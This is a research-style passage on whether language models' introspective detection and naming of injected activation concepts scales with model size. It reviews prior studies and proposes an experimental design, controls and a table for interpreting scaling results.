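With enough training, a small model can do much better at detecting and naming injected concepts than Claude Opus 4.1 did without that training. In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman report that a small open model learned to detect injected concepts with 100 percent accuracy and to name them with 84 percent accuracy. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* summarises work in which Rivera and Africa reached up to 95.5 percent detection and 71.2 percent naming on new concepts, without false alarms.

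These scores show that a model doesn't need to be very large to detect an injection, but not that a small model has gained general self-knowledge. Thompson and colleagues found that training on detection had only limited transfer to naming the concept, and that training on either task had only limited transfer to controlling a concept in the model's own activations. The training may have taught a narrow skill that the test happens to measure.

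Large size isn't sufficient either. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no case that met Lindsey's strict criteria, even after a search over layers and injection strengths. The same model had reported injections in up to 31.7 percent of its answers in the experiment where "apple" was the most common wrong guess. Differences in prompts, vectors and grading can evidently determine whether the same model produces a positive result.

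*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B to see whether introspection appears only in large models and, as its subtitle indicates, found partial introspection. A simple size threshold would not easily explain why this small model has some ability to introspect while a much larger one apparently has none.

The most extensive comparison, Shiller's *LLM Introspection* (2026), repeated existing injection experiments on a wide range of models and tested several explanations that don't involve introspection. The results were "fairly messy", and these explanations could account for much of what had looked like introspection. Models also deny having mental states because of what they have learned about being an AI, which can hide a correct detection. Shiller notes that outsiders can't directly examine the leading companies' models, which are the most plausible candidates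 for introspection, and argues that researchers with access now have to show that those models are different.

*Introspection or entropy* tests one of these alternatives, a general bias towards "yes", by comparing models' answers to the question about injected thoughts with their answers to unrelated factual questions. It concludes that current open models don't meet Lindsey's requirements for introspection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, models also failed to distinguish injections from odd prompts. Given both results, if the detection rate rises with model size, the same controls are needed at every size, because a control that only the largest model passes can't show why the smaller ones scored lower.

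### Setting up a scaling run

The existing experiments suggest the following design for a test of self-explanation across sizes.

1. Use at least seven sizes from one family, with the same final training, and at least two sizes from a second family.
2. Choose the test items before training. Every model should describe the same held-out topics or planted facts, including some with unexpected answers.
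3. Take the same number of layers from each model, at the same relative depths, and train on the same number of vectors. Choose the best layer on separate validation items, and report both its score and the average.
4. Train adapters of equal rank, then repeat with equal numbers of trainable numbers. A low-rank map has 2dr of them, where r is its rank, so rank 64 in the 72B Qwen corresponds to rank 146 in the 7B model.
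5. Use one fixed scorer, one limit on answer length and the same number of candidates for all sizes.
6. Give every size the same budget for elicitation, such as searching for a good scale or training a bias vector. Report scores before and after.
7. Train each adapter with at least three seeds.

Detecting a trend with size depends heavily on how many sizes are tested. If size had no effect, the scores of four models would still fall in order of size once in 24 times. Suppose individual models differ from the overall trend by 8 points for reasons unrelated to size, about as large as the reversal between the 14B and 32B Qwen. A straight line through 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B would then need a slope of about 14 points per doubling in size to be distinguishable from zero at the usual 5 percent level. Adding the 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B Qwen-2.5 models would reduce the required slope to a little over 3 points.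 Adding test topics would not have the same effect, because it reduces the error in each model's score but not the differences between models.

The experimenter then has to run several controls at every size, including a shuffle within topics or categories. Another control is the highest score from blind baselines, which include a constant description and an explainer trained without useful vectors. A text-only baseline shows what a model of the same size could say without activations, and a linear probe measures how easy the target is to read. Finally, explainers of different sizes and families should describe the same targets, using maps trained on the same amount of unlabelled text.

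For concept injection, the controls are trials without an injection, random vectors, unrelated yes-or-no questions and prompts that make a concept salient without changing any activations. The experimenter should count detection and naming separately, since one can improve without the other.

The comparison requires a moderate amount of computing. Based on Pepper and colleagues' training times, training one adapter at each of their four model sizes would take roughly 50 to 75 GPU-hours, or about 140 to 220 with three seeds. Testing explainers on one another's activations would add to that total.

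### Reading the results

Most of the possible outcomes would include a rising matched score. What distinguishes them is how the controls change:

| Result as models get larger | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The blind score rises as much as the matched score | Better guessing |
| The activation gain rises only when the scorer grows too | Better scoring |
| The gain rises on predictable items but not on unusual ones | More knowledge to complete weak hints |
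| A linear probe improves as much as the explainer | Activations that are easier to read |
| The average over layers rises, but the best layer's score doesn't | More layers with readable content |
| Scores rise by default but not after equal elicitation | Greater readiness to report |
| Larger explainers do better on a fixed target, including on unusual items, and outsiders improve as much as the target | Better reading in general |
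| The self-advantage grows, and the target keeps its lead when it has to learn an unfamiliar vector format | Growing privileged access |
| Matched and text-only scores are both close to the maximum | A test that is too easy to show a difference |

More than one row can apply. For example, a larger model may both know more and read better, and the gain would then rise on predictable and unusual items, but more on the predictable ones. The experimenter should decide in advance how large a change would count for each row, and call the result unsettled if it depends on one layer, one adapter or one scoring scale.

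Of the explanations in the table, blind guessing and a growing scorer can't account for the Qwen-2.5 results, because the retrieval test controls for both. The larger model may read activations better, but it may also have more knowledge, clearer activations or more readable layers. The most useful additions would be a linear probe at each size and a run in which the 72B model describes the 7B model's vectors. If the probe improved little with size and the 72B model described those vectors much better than the 7B model did, especially for unusual topics, it would be reasonable to conclude that the larger model reads activations better.
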